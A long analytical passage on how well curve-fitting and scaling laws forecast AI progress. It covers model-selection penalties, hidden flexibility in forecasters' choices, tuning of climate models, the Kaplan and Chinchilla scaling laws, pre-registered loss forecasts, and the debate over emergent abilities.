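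For example, suppose a curve with two free parameters has a log-likelihood of −20.0, and a more flexible curve with four has −18.5. The flexible curve makes the observed data about 4.5 times as probable. But after subtracting one for each free parameter, its score is −22.5 and the simpler curve's is −22.0, so we should expect the simpler curve to do slightly better on new data.

That margin is small, but the simple score penalizes flexible curves too little when there are few data points. *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science* (Steele and Werndl, 2016) gives a corrected version for small samples, which subtracts a further k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. With only ten yearly scores, the simpler curve gets −22.9 and the flexible one −26.5, a much clearer difference. Many capability trends have few enough data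 points for this correction to matter.

Steele and Werndl interpret the penalty as a correction for testing a model on data already used to set its parameters. They interpret the penalty in another common score, the Bayesian information criterion, in much the same way. This score is meant to identify the true model rather than the most accurate one. On the same scale, its penalty for each parameter is half the natural logarithm of the number of data points, or about 1.2 for ten points and 3.0 for 400.

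Some penalty is necessary because adding parameters never makes the best fit worse. Forster (2006), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success*, illustrates this with the planets. Copernicus built their paths out of circles moving on circles, and with enough circles his method can match any set of observations as closely as we like. If only fit mattered, we would have to prefer such a collection of circles to Kepler's ellipses, which fit only approximately. Forster regards Akaike's penalty as an estimate of how much of a fit is "fudged".

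Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use Akaike's result to explain when prediction should count for more than accommodation. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when people don't guard against overfitting. In their example, Penny Predictor bases her theory on the first part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator has all the data before proposing a theory that also fits it. Hitchcock and Sober ask whether we should expect Penny's theory to do better on future data.

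Hitchcock and Sober's answer depends on what else we know. If the two women propose the same theory, it is equally accurate whoever proposed it. If they propose different theories and we can calculate both scores, we should go by the scores. For example, if one woman proposes the two-parameter curve from the example above and the other proposes the four-parameter curve, the first curve scores −22.0 and the second −22.5 no matter which is Penny's, so it doesn't matter who saw the data first.

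But if we can't inspect the theories, or don't know how the women arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit the first part of the data, and we have no such evidence about Annie. We are in the same position with the man in Maher's coin example, whose method we can't see.

I think inspecting a finished formula is often not enough, because a count of its parameters leaves out everything the forecaster tried before settling on it. Douglas and Magnus also think that successful predictions usefully supplement scores like Akaike's, partly because those scores are valid only under certain assumptions. Forster notes doubts about whether the assumptions hold even for models of planetary motion, and Akaike's theorem doesn't apply at all to a model with as many parameters as data points.

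Forster prefers leave-one-out cross-validation. You leave out one data point, fit the model to the others, measure how far its prediction is from the point you left out, and repeat this for every point. For example, suppose the data are 1, 2 and 6, and the model says they all vary around a single average. The average is 3, and the mean squared error is 4.7. If you predict each number from the average of the other two, the mean squared error is 10.5. The first fit looked better than it should have because each number helped set the average used to predict it.

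This method needs fewer assumptions and shows which points the model predicts badly, but it is often too easy a test for a trend over time. If you leave out the result for 2021 and keep those for 2020 and 2022, almost any smooth curve fitted to the remaining data will land close to the missing point. A forecast is about what happens after the last point, so a backtest on the later years is more informative.

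Akaike's score has the same limitation. Forster defines the accuracy it estimates by imagining new observations drawn from the same stretch of a planet's path. Steele and Werndl point out that such scores assume the process producing the data doesn't change. So a good score is a reason to trust a curve on new data like the old data, but it is little evidence of how the curve will do far outside the old data's range.

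Suppose one curve has an AI capability doubling at a steady rate of 1.1 times a year. In another, the rate starts at one doubling a year and rises by 0.04 doublings a year each year. With suitable starting points, the two curves stay within about 4.4% of each other for the first five years. After ten years the second is twice as high as the first, and after twenty it is 67 times as high. No score based on five years of noisy measurements could reliably tell them apart, and the rival curves for actual AI trends are similarly hard to distinguish.

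Forster also thinks all of these scores leave out an important kind of success, which is agreement between separate fits. Kepler's third law says that the cube of a planet's distance from the sun, divided by the square of the time it takes to orbit, is the same for every planet. If you fit each planet's path separately, that agreement doesn't improve your score, yet it is some of the best evidence for Kepler's system. The equivalent for a scaling law would be different research groups independently finding the same exponents with different language models.

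### Choices made after seeing the data

Deborah Mayo calls a test of a hypothesis severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed the test if it were false. She uses this idea to sharpen the reply to Giere. She grants that a hypothesis built from the data is sure to fit them whatever they turn out to be, but argues that the fit gives no support only if it was also sure to happen whether or not the hypothesis is true.

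Her example is the average test score of a class. You add up the scores, divide by the number of students, and conclude that the average is, say, 1,100. You used every score to construct this hypothesis, and you would have found some average whatever the scores were. But if the average weren't 1,100, you could not have got that figure from the scores, so the hypothesis has passed an extremely severe test on the same data you used to build it.

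In 1959, the statistician Leslie Kish described a study that compared many infant experiences, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting and how well the children adjusted to school. The researchers found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to turn up by chance. If researchers make 100 independent comparisons where no real relationship exists, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant anyway, they should expect five false findings. The chance of at least one is over 99%.

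Hitchcock and Sober complain that Mayo uses one definition of severity for the class average and another for studies like Kish's. Mayo replied that both express a single idea. I think the important difference is that the question about the class was chosen before anyone looked at the scores, whereas an investigator in a study like Kish's can look through the results before deciding which correlation to report. The formula for a correlation is the same whether the investigator tested one or a hundred, so we can't tell from it how much freedom the investigator had to choose.

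AI forecasters have a lot of this hidden flexibility. They choose which benchmark to use, when the trend starts, which AI systems count as leading, and what shape of curve to fit. Four benchmarks, three starting dates and three shapes already give 36 possible forecasts. The one a forecaster publishes may have only two free parameters, and Akaike's score will subtract only two points for them.

Suppose a forecaster tests a curve on held-out data. A correct curve would pass with probability 0.8, and a useless one with probability 0.1. If she tries only one curve and it passes, the likelihood ratio is 8. But suppose she tries twelve and reports one that passed. If all twelve are useless and pass or fail independently, at least one will pass about 72% of the time. For a reader who hears only that she found a curve that passed, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.72, or about 1.4. In practice,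 curves fitted to the same data tend to pass or fail together, so the loss of support is usually smaller. It is still a good reason to ask forecasters how many curves they tried, and to ask to see the ones that failed.

Leaving out awkward data is another choice people often make after seeing the result. Mayo defends a famous case from the eclipse of 1919, when two expeditions tested the prediction of Einstein's general relativity that the sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. Two sets of results supported Einstein and a third seemed to contradict him, but the astronomers rejected the third because they concluded that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo thinks the evidence about the mirror justified this, while Robert Hudson has argued that there was reason to doubt the explanation. Both were addressing the right question, which is whether anything was wrong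 with the measurement apart from its disagreement with the theory. A forecaster who drops an unusually weak AI system from a trend should have to answer the same question.

### The dispute over tuned climate models

Climate scientists face a similar problem with much larger models. Climate models can't directly represent some processes, such as the behaviour of clouds, because they are too small or too poorly understood. Modellers replace these processes with simplified formulas and often adjust their numbers until the model's output matches observations, which is called tuning or calibration. The 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change states that "the quantities that are tuned cannot be used in model evaluation".

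Steele and Werndl think this is too strict. They argue that tuning is just a comparison between versions of a model, and that the same data can then favour one model over another, as with the open slope. One of their examples is a 2002 study of about 250 years of warming, in which Harvey and Kaufmann compared models that included only human influences on the climate with models that also included natural ones. They left two numbers open in both. One was the cooling effect of aerosols, which are small particles in the air, many of them from industry. The other was climate sensitivity, the amount of warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide.

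The versions that best fitted the temperature records all included natural influences. The same records also halved the range of plausible values for the aerosol effect. It was legitimate to use the same data both to set the models' parameters and to choose between the models, because every model could be adjusted to the data in the same way.

The philosopher Mathias Frisch defends a moderate form of the climate scientists' view. If modellers tune a model to match past temperatures, he argues, the match is weaker evidence that the model will predict future temperatures than it would be without tuning. An untuned match gives us more reason to think that the model represents the important processes correctly. In *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, Frisch (2014) calls this kind of correctness "epistemically opaque", meaning that we could hardly detect it in any other way.

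Tuning can hide two errors that cancel out. Suppose greenhouse gases have caused 1.2 degrees of warming and aerosols 0.4 degrees of cooling, for a net warming of 0.8 degrees. A model with 1.6 degrees of warming and 0.8 degrees of cooling also gives 0.8, so it fits the past perfectly. If the warming from greenhouse gases then doubles and the aerosols disappear, the real warming will be 2.4 degrees, but the model will predict 3.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* warns that errors which cancel today may not keep doing so as greenhouse gases increase.

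Steele and Werndl's method could handle this example. If we wrote down both versions beforehand, we would see that past temperatures can't distinguish between them, and we wouldn't treat either one's fit as a reason to trust its forecast. But nobody can write down every version of a full climate model and say how plausible each was. Outsiders often can't even find out what the modellers tuned, although *Tuning in to climate models* (Gavin 2016) described them as becoming more open about it. So I think Steele and Werndl are right about the logic, and Frisch is right about what a reader should conclude when she can't see how much adjusting went on. The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Frisch's argument gives an untuned fit no advantage if we are already confident that the model represents the key processes correctly, and Steele and Werndl's *Model-Selection Theory* calls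 the usual intuitions about tuning too crude, not baseless.

Steele and Werndl also accept two worries that are more serious and have little to do with tuning. The first is that the past may not be relevant. If the climate behaves differently once it is warmer than anyone has observed, a good fit with the twentieth century doesn't favour one forecast over another, and testing the model on separate past data doesn't help. The second is that the true model may be one nobody has thought of, and we usually can't estimate how probable such a model would make the evidence.

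Both worries apply to AI forecasts, as does the danger that errors cancel out. A timeline model might overestimate the gains from better algorithms, underestimate the gains from bigger budgets, and still match past progress. It would then overestimate future progress if budgets stopped growing.

In other ways AI forecasters are worse off than climate modellers. A climate model has a core of well-established physics, so Worrall's condition is at least partly met when modellers tune one of its numbers. A curve fitted to AI test scores has nothing comparable behind it. Climate models also produce many results besides the tuned one. They reproduce the brief cooling that follows large volcanic eruptions, for instance, which helps check whether they work for the right reasons. A trend curve usually produces only one number a year, so there is less to check it against.

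But AI forecasters have some advantages over climate scientists. Researchers can train hundreds of small language models to test a scaling law, whereas climate scientists have only one Earth to observe. Someone who publishes a curve for next year's AI systems can also find out next year whether she was right. Long-range forecasts are harder to check in both fields. Steele and Werndl quote a complaint by the climate scientist David Stainforth and his colleagues that modellers replace a climate model long before anyone can check its long-range forecasts, and the same is true of a forecast about AI in 2040.

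## Have scaling laws predicted the training loss of larger models?

Scaling laws have predicted the training loss of larger models, sometimes to within a fraction of a percent, when developers trained the larger model in much the same way as the smaller ones. The first influential scaling law for language models also fitted its data well, but it led developers to build models that were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

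### From small runs to a forecast

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, describe a typical procedure. They use five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations. Each budget is enough to train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot, so they train several sizes at each one. For each size they try different learning rates (how much each training step changes the model's weights) and batch sizes (how much text goes into each step), and they keep the run with the lowest loss.

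A computer then adjusts the free parameters to fit the formula as closely as possible to those lowest losses. The fit gives large misses less weight than squaring them would, so a few unusual runs have less influence on the curve. To forecast a larger model's loss, the researchers keep the fitted parameters fixed and enter that model's size and amount of training data into the formula. They then train the model and compare its actual loss with the forecast.

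Researchers make choices at nearly every step, and can make most of them after seeing some results. One such choice is the formula. The 2022 version adds a term for model size to a term for training data. Wang and colleagues include one more free parameter, which lets the two terms interact. This reduced the average error from 0.48% to 0.13% for one model design and from 0.62% to 0.11% for another. An extra parameter was almost certain to improve the fit, but the simpler formula had its largest errors at the smallest and largest budgets, which is a bad sign for extending it to even larger ones.

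Researchers fitting a scaling law also choose which runs to leave out. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the 2022 law, they dropped five runs with losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. These runs used very little training text for the size of their models, but nobody knows exactly why their losses were so high. Besiroglu and colleagues also checked that their main criticism of the original fit held with the five runs included, which makes the criticism more credible.

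Researchers also have to decide what counts as a run's final loss. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss drops as they do. The loss partway through a long run is therefore higher than the final loss of a shorter run that trained on the same amount of text as the long run had by that point. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of two designs can reverse during this last stage.

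*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling-law studies, found that they vary in formula, training setup and fitting method, and that each of these choices can affect the conclusions. The choices are not improper in themselves, but a researcher who makes them after seeing the large model's loss has accommodated that loss rather than predicted it, even if she never included it in the fit.

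### The 2020 law and the 2022 revision

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They showed that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its parameters, data and compute increase over many orders of magnitude. They also concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.5 times as big and train it on only about 1.8 times as much text.

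Hoffmann and colleagues tested this advice in 2022 with more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split between size and data in three ways. First they trained models of fixed sizes on different amounts of text. Then they fixed the compute budget and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Finally they fitted the formula with five free parameters. They concluded that a developer who doubles a model's size should also double its training data.

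They then trained a model, Chinchilla, according to the new advice. It had 70 billion parameters and used about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier and much larger model from the same company, but did substantially better on a range of tasks. This was a real test of the new advice, since Chinchilla could easily have done worse than Gopher if the 2020 advice had been right.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about what went wrong in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan's team had kept the same for runs of different lengths. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), Porian and colleagues pointed in 2024 to other choices, such as whether to count the parameters that convert words into numbers, how slowly to raise the learning rate at the start, and whether to tune the settings separately for each model size. These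 choices matter most for small models, which supply most of the data for a scaling law. Lourie and colleagues' own experiments suggest that tuning matters much more than how one counts parameters.

A law could fit the losses so well and still recommend the wrong model because the loss changes very little near the best split between model size and data. Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the 2022 formula gives a loss of 1.97 for a model of Chinchilla's size and data. Training compute is roughly proportional to size times data, so a model four times as big, trained on a quarter of the text, uses about the same compute. The formula gives that model a loss of 1.99, which is less than 1% higher, so a forecaster could get both losses right to within 1% and still not know which model to build.

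That small difference matters because, by the same formula, a model with the right proportions could reach a loss of 1.99 with only a little over half the compute.

The 2020 fit was good evidence that loss would keep falling as developers scaled up, because someone who expected progress to stop would not have predicted such a smooth decline. But it gave little reason to trust the law's balance between model size and training data, because a law that implied a quite different balance would have predicted almost the same losses.

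### An error in one of the 2022 fits

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula from 2022 implied that developers should use about 70 tokens of text per parameter, but their other two methods implied about 20. They trained Chinchilla with 20.

Besiroglu and colleagues found that the search for the formula's best-fitting constants had stopped too early. Hoffmann's team had set the program to minimize the average error over all the runs instead of the sum, which made the quantity so small that the program treated further improvements as negligible. A lead author from Hoffmann's team confirmed the mistake. When Besiroglu and colleagues let the search finish, the best ratio according to the formula was also about 20 tokens per parameter.

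The same mistake made the original result look far more precise than it was. The published range for the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. The published paper also rounded another exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

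The disagreement between the three methods was a clue that something was wrong with the third. After Besiroglu and colleagues corrected it, all three agreed. Forster values this kind of agreement between separate fits in Kepler's astronomy. The agreement supports the 20-token advice better than a close fit by any one method would, although all three used models from the same laboratory and could share its other errors.

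### Forecasts made before the result

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of a large model's loss. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI says it fitted a power law with a loss floor (like E in the 2022 formula) to smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the forecast.

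If OpenAI's account is accurate, it predicted GPT-4's loss before anyone knew the result. But outsiders can't check when it made the forecast, because it published the forecast and the result together. It also didn't disclose GPT-4's size, data or compute, so nobody else can repeat the calculation. And a company might not publish a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, avoided most of these problems. It trained 81 small models with one recipe, fitted a scaling law to them, and registered in advance a forecast of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters. Training that model took 10^23 operations, about 300 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

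This is probably the most convincing such success, though some of the precision may be luck. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reports that different random starting weights can change a model's loss by up to 4%, and Marin trained only one model at its largest budget.

The method also works outside language. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained models to classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They fitted the 2022 formula to 136 results from small models and then trained five larger ones, using up to 113 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit. The forecasts were off by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at worst.

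The test was easier than those percentages suggest. The five measured losses ranged only from 0.786 to 0.758, so a guess of 0.77 for all of them would have been off by about 2% at most. Comparing the predicted and measured improvements is more informative. The loss fell by 0.028 from the smallest of the five models to the largest, and the law had predicted a fall of 0.024. That is still a good forecast, and a critic who expected no further improvement from larger models would have been wrong.

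The larger runs also used batches 32 times as big as the small runs did, and they went through the data nearly three times, whereas the small models saw less than one full pass. The forecast held up despite these differences, which counts in its favour. But Uslu and colleagues measured loss on the training data, and in the later passes the models had seen those jets before. Some memorization could have lowered the measured loss a little and offset an error elsewhere.

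The test also didn't cover the law's most surprising implication, that the best model for a billion jets would have at most 100,000 parameters, fewer than any model in the study. Uslu and colleagues sensibly treat this as a rough extrapolation, and they haven't trained such a model. So the study confirms the predicted losses much better than the recommended model size, and the 2020 law went wrong on recommended size.

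### Forecasts of runs left out of the fit

Most published tests are backtests, which are easier to pass than Marin's test. Researchers leave the large runs out of the fit but may already know those runs' losses when they choose the formula.

*Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such test of a new formula, called Farseer, which was developed from about 1,000 language models. The test used six runs outside the range or grid of the fitted ones, including one of a model with 25.1 billion parameters. Farseer's predictions of loss were off by 0.47% for that model and by 0.50% on average across all six runs, compared with an average of 2.68% for the 2022 formula.

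Farseer has nine free parameters and the 2022 formula has five, but with hundreds of runs to fit, Akaike's penalty for the extra four is trivial. The researchers had more freedom than the parameter count suggests, because they also searched for the formula. To describe how the effect of data depends on model size, they tried all 81 combinations of three kinds of function in four places and kept the one that fitted best. They ran this search on the fitted runs, so it doesn't spoil the test by itself. But when they describe the test, they don't say that they trained the six models after settling on the formula, so we should treat these as left-out results and not as forecasts made in advance.

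Even with that discount, an error five times smaller is good evidence that Farseer describes this range better than the 2022 formula does. It is much weaker evidence about what happens far beyond this range. As model size grows without limit, the loss in Farseer's fitted formula falls almost to zero, which would implausibly mean that text is almost perfectly predictable.

Marin's models allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of test. *Meta Models* (2026) gives errors for the seven larger Marin runs, three each at 10^21 and 10^22 operations and one at 10^23. The Marin team's earlier forecasts were off by 0.018 on average, while a fit of the 2022 formula to the same small runs was off by 0.149. A machine-learning system that corrected the 2022 formula had the smallest average error, 0.009.

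The machine-learning system had the smallest error, but its designers worked on it after Marin's results were available, so the Marin team's forecast deserves more credit than the ranking gives it. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) also tests scaling laws on these seven runs, and other researchers will presumably do the same. Each time someone keeps a method because it does well on these runs, the runs become a little less like held-out data.

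The best method's errors also grew the further it extrapolated, from about 0.005 at 10^21 operations to 0.006 at 10^22 and 0.032 at 10^23. One run is too few to establish a pattern, but there are good reasons to expect errors to grow with distance.

### The loss floor and distance from the data

Small models have losses far above the floor that would remain however much size or data increased, so their results give little information about where that floor is. A curve with a higher floor and a faster fall towards it can fit the small runs about as well as one with a lower floor and a slower fall.

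The original and corrected versions of the 2022 formula happen to illustrate this nicely. These are the losses they imply, using Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded numbers:

| Parameters and training tokens | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion and 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 1 trillion and 20 trillion | 1.795 | 1.878 |
| No limit (the loss floor) | 1.693 | 1.817 |

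The two versions agree almost exactly on the first model, which is well inside the range of the data. They differ by 2.7% for a model like Chinchilla and by about 7% at the floor. The original fit was a mistake, so we should expect two competent fits to differ by less than this.

Lourie and colleagues show that competent fits diverge too. They made several independent estimates of a scaling law, each from 128 runs with models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The estimates agreed well near the data but spread apart when extrapolated, mainly because they had different values for the floor. The researchers think nobody can estimate the floor reliably until the loss begins to level off.

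Assumptions about the floor, the loss that a fitted law approaches as models grow, can affect which model design to choose. Lourie and colleagues compared pre-norm and post-norm, two designs that rescale the signals inside the model at different points. They fitted laws to models with 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked them on models with 134 million. Post-norm eventually overtakes pre-norm if each design has its own floor, but pre-norm stays ahead if they share one. Both assumptions predicted the larger models' loss about equally well, so the check didn't settle which design would win. Lourie and colleagues preferred pre-norm partly because it did better at sizes near those tested and was easier to tune.

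The forecast also depends on how well the small models are tuned. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of settings for each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one clearly but not estimate it precisely, and they needed 256 to get an accurate estimate. Small models are very sensitive to their settings, so a curve fitted to carelessly tuned models may mostly reflect tuning mistakes.

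Uncertainty about the exponent also grows with distance, as Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, explain. Suppose that we know the floor and that the rest of the loss shrinks as a power of compute. If our exponent is wrong by 0.01, our forecast of the part above the floor will be off by a factor of:

(how many times more compute the large run uses)^0.01

That is about 5% for a run with 100 times the compute and 10% for one with 10,000 times. Not knowing the floor adds uncertainty, and the errors in the floor and the exponent are linked because a fit can offset a change in one with a change in the other.

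A small percentage error in the total loss can be a much larger error in the part that developers can still reduce. In the corrected 2022 formula, the irreducible floor makes up 92% of a Chinchilla-sized model's loss, so a 0.5% error in the total is an error of about 6% in the rest. By the same formula, developers would need roughly 40% more compute to reduce the total loss by 0.5%. Predicting the loss to within 0.5% is impressive for some purposes, but a developer choosing between two designs may need a more accurate forecast.

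### When the training recipe changes

All the successful forecasts were for models that developers trained in much the same way as the small ones. Zhao and Ren point out that a change in the data or the training method can change the curve. Researchers can then infer little about the new models from the old fit, however precisely they estimated it.

Developers may have to make such a change when they run short of good text and start to repeat it. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters on mixtures that repeated the best web pages. In one mixture, an 850-million-parameter model saw the top 5% of pages about 16 times. An ordinary scaling curve fitted these models well but predicted too low a loss for larger ones. A formula that included repetition predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters to within 0.96%. *InfoLaw*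 measured loss on five sets of test questions, so its results aren't directly comparable with the other figures here.

The form of the scaling law has changed repeatedly since 2020, and each new version accommodates the failures of the last. This gives some support to the criticism that scaling laws work only until something important changes, and that researchers then write a new law. But Lakatos would accept such revisions if the new versions also predict new results, and some of them have.

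There is good evidence that loss falls smoothly as compute increases. The trend has held when developers used a hundred or several hundred times more compute than in the fitted runs, and, if OpenAI's account is right, about ten thousand times more. These results would have been very unlikely if improvement usually stopped soon after the largest model in the fit. But they would have been just as likely whether the curve bends at a million times the compute or continues, so they give us little reason to prefer one view of the distant future over another.

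Scaling laws also don't predict when anyone will pay for the larger run, or whether the developer will still use the same training recipe. Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, we wouldn't know what the model could do.

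## Do scaling laws predict abilities as well as they predict loss?

Scaling laws predict scores on particular tasks less reliably than they predict loss. Some forecasts have come within a few percentage points of the actual scores, but mostly on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) where smaller models already did better than chance. When the smaller models fail completely, forecasters have almost nothing to extrapolate from.

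### How a steady gain becomes a sudden one

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model passes only if it gets every step right. If the steps are independent and equally hard, its chance of passing is its chance on one step raised to the tenth power:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task takes ten steps and every step must be right, a model that improves from 50% to 80% on each step still fails almost nine times in ten. The smaller improvement from 80% to 95% then raises its score by 49 points. On a test with 100 of these tasks, a model at 50% per step would probably score zero, the same as a model that was nowhere near able to do them.

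Loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right text. A loss of 0.22 on each step means 80% success, and a loss of 0.05 means 95%. So in this example:

score = exp(−10 × loss per step)

With this formula, a forecaster could turn a good forecast of the loss per step into a good forecast of the score. But she usually knows only the average loss over ordinary text, and two models with the same average can perform very differently on these steps. Real steps also aren't independent, since a model may notice a mistake and correct it.

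Pass marks can also make steady improvement look like a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a pass rate as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold, and uses this to explain many reported jumps. Suppose the scores of a model's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the pass mark is 60. As the average score rises from 45 to 50, 55, 60 and 65, the pass rate rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%.

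### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collects dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then did much better. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while some trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

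An instructive case is a test of whether a model understands a word in context. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and it beat chance. The flat results up to GPT-3 were equally likely whether models of this kind would never learn the task or would learn it at the next size up, so they gave no reason to prefer either view.

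Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sudden jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of metric. According to Quanta Magazine, they scored each sum by how many of its digits were correct, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. Performance then improved gradually as models got larger.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks where small models scored near chance, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving. But they didn't think strict scoring fully explained emergence, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, where a model can't fail through a small mistake in a long answer.

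Later results give some support to the view that the choice of metric doesn't fully explain sudden jumps in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) used two continuous metrics on exam questions, including the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Both metrics began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists modular arithmetic and phonetic transliteration among the tasks that still jump under other metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small addition models that differed only in their random seeds. The models' results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous metric. Near a tipping point where results split like this, a forecast could get the average score right but be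 wrong about nearly every individual model.

The choice of metric clearly creates some of the jumps, but probably not all of them. Either way, knowing that models are improving smoothly at the individual steps doesn't much help a forecaster predict when one will pass the ten-step task, unless she can convert that improvement into a pass rate. Wei and colleagues say that their loss measurements don't allow anyone to predict the scale at which an ability will emerge.

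Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict from loss because the steps of the calculation weaken the correlation with training compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed these steps in five families of models. On a set of difficult science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% after they divided the probability of the right answer by the total for all the answer options, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

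Wrong answers make multiple-choice accuracy hard to predict from loss. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, but raises the probability of a wrong answer from 1% to 5%. Its loss on the right answer has improved, yet it now picks the wrong one. A forecaster must also predict how the probabilities of wrong answers will change. Using a continuous metric doesn't solve this if the metric also depends on those probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues found that one such metric, the Brier score, did not restore predictability.

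### GPT-4's coding scores and a trend that reversed

OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's coding results as well as its loss. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it registered its forecasts before training ended, using only information from before training began and models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The test was HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average of the logarithm of the pass rate:

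−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^−k

C is training compute, and α and k are the free parameters. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and split the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

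Like the loss forecast, this was a real prediction if OpenAI's account is right, and it is evidence against the view that coding ability would stop improving or improve erratically. But OpenAI reports it for only part of the benchmark. Estimating the logarithm of a pass rate requires a model to succeed at least occasionally, and small models almost never solve the hardest problems, which are where a new ability would show up.

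Most people also care more about a model's average pass rate than about the average logarithm. If a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, its average pass rate is 30%. If it solves one 90% of the time and the other 10%, its average pass rate is 50%. The average logarithm is the same in both cases, because 0.3 × 0.3 equals 0.9 × 0.1. So OpenAI could forecast the average logarithm perfectly within a group and still not know what share of the problems GPT-4 would solve.

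The same report describes a trend that reversed. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, models must judge whether a bet was a good one when a sensible bet has lost or a foolish one has won. Scores had fallen as models got bigger, but GPT-4 did well. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have got even the direction of the change wrong. Because so little is known about how OpenAI built GPT-4, we can't say how much of the reversal came from scale.

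### How many tasks follow a regular curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported a regular link between loss and task performance. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate.

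They also found that the text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. When they measured loss on ordinary web pages, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a question-answering task, than models trained on another. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

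The 39% depends on which tasks the earlier study included and how large its models were, so it isn't a general success rate. In one case, Lourie and colleagues attribute the lack of a trend to models whose losses were too similar, and a trend appeared with a wider range. They also say that better techniques may overcome the problem. Still, their count is good evidence that a forecaster can't assume a new task will follow a regular curve.

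### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

The most encouraging tests skip the loss and fit accuracy to training compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, did this for twelve benchmarks with a formula that has two free parameters:

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

If α is about 0.3, the left side halves with every tenfold increase in compute. A model that scores 0.2% would rise to 4%, 20%, 45%, 67% and 82% over five such increases. The formula can therefore produce a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off without a separate parameter for each. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as zero.

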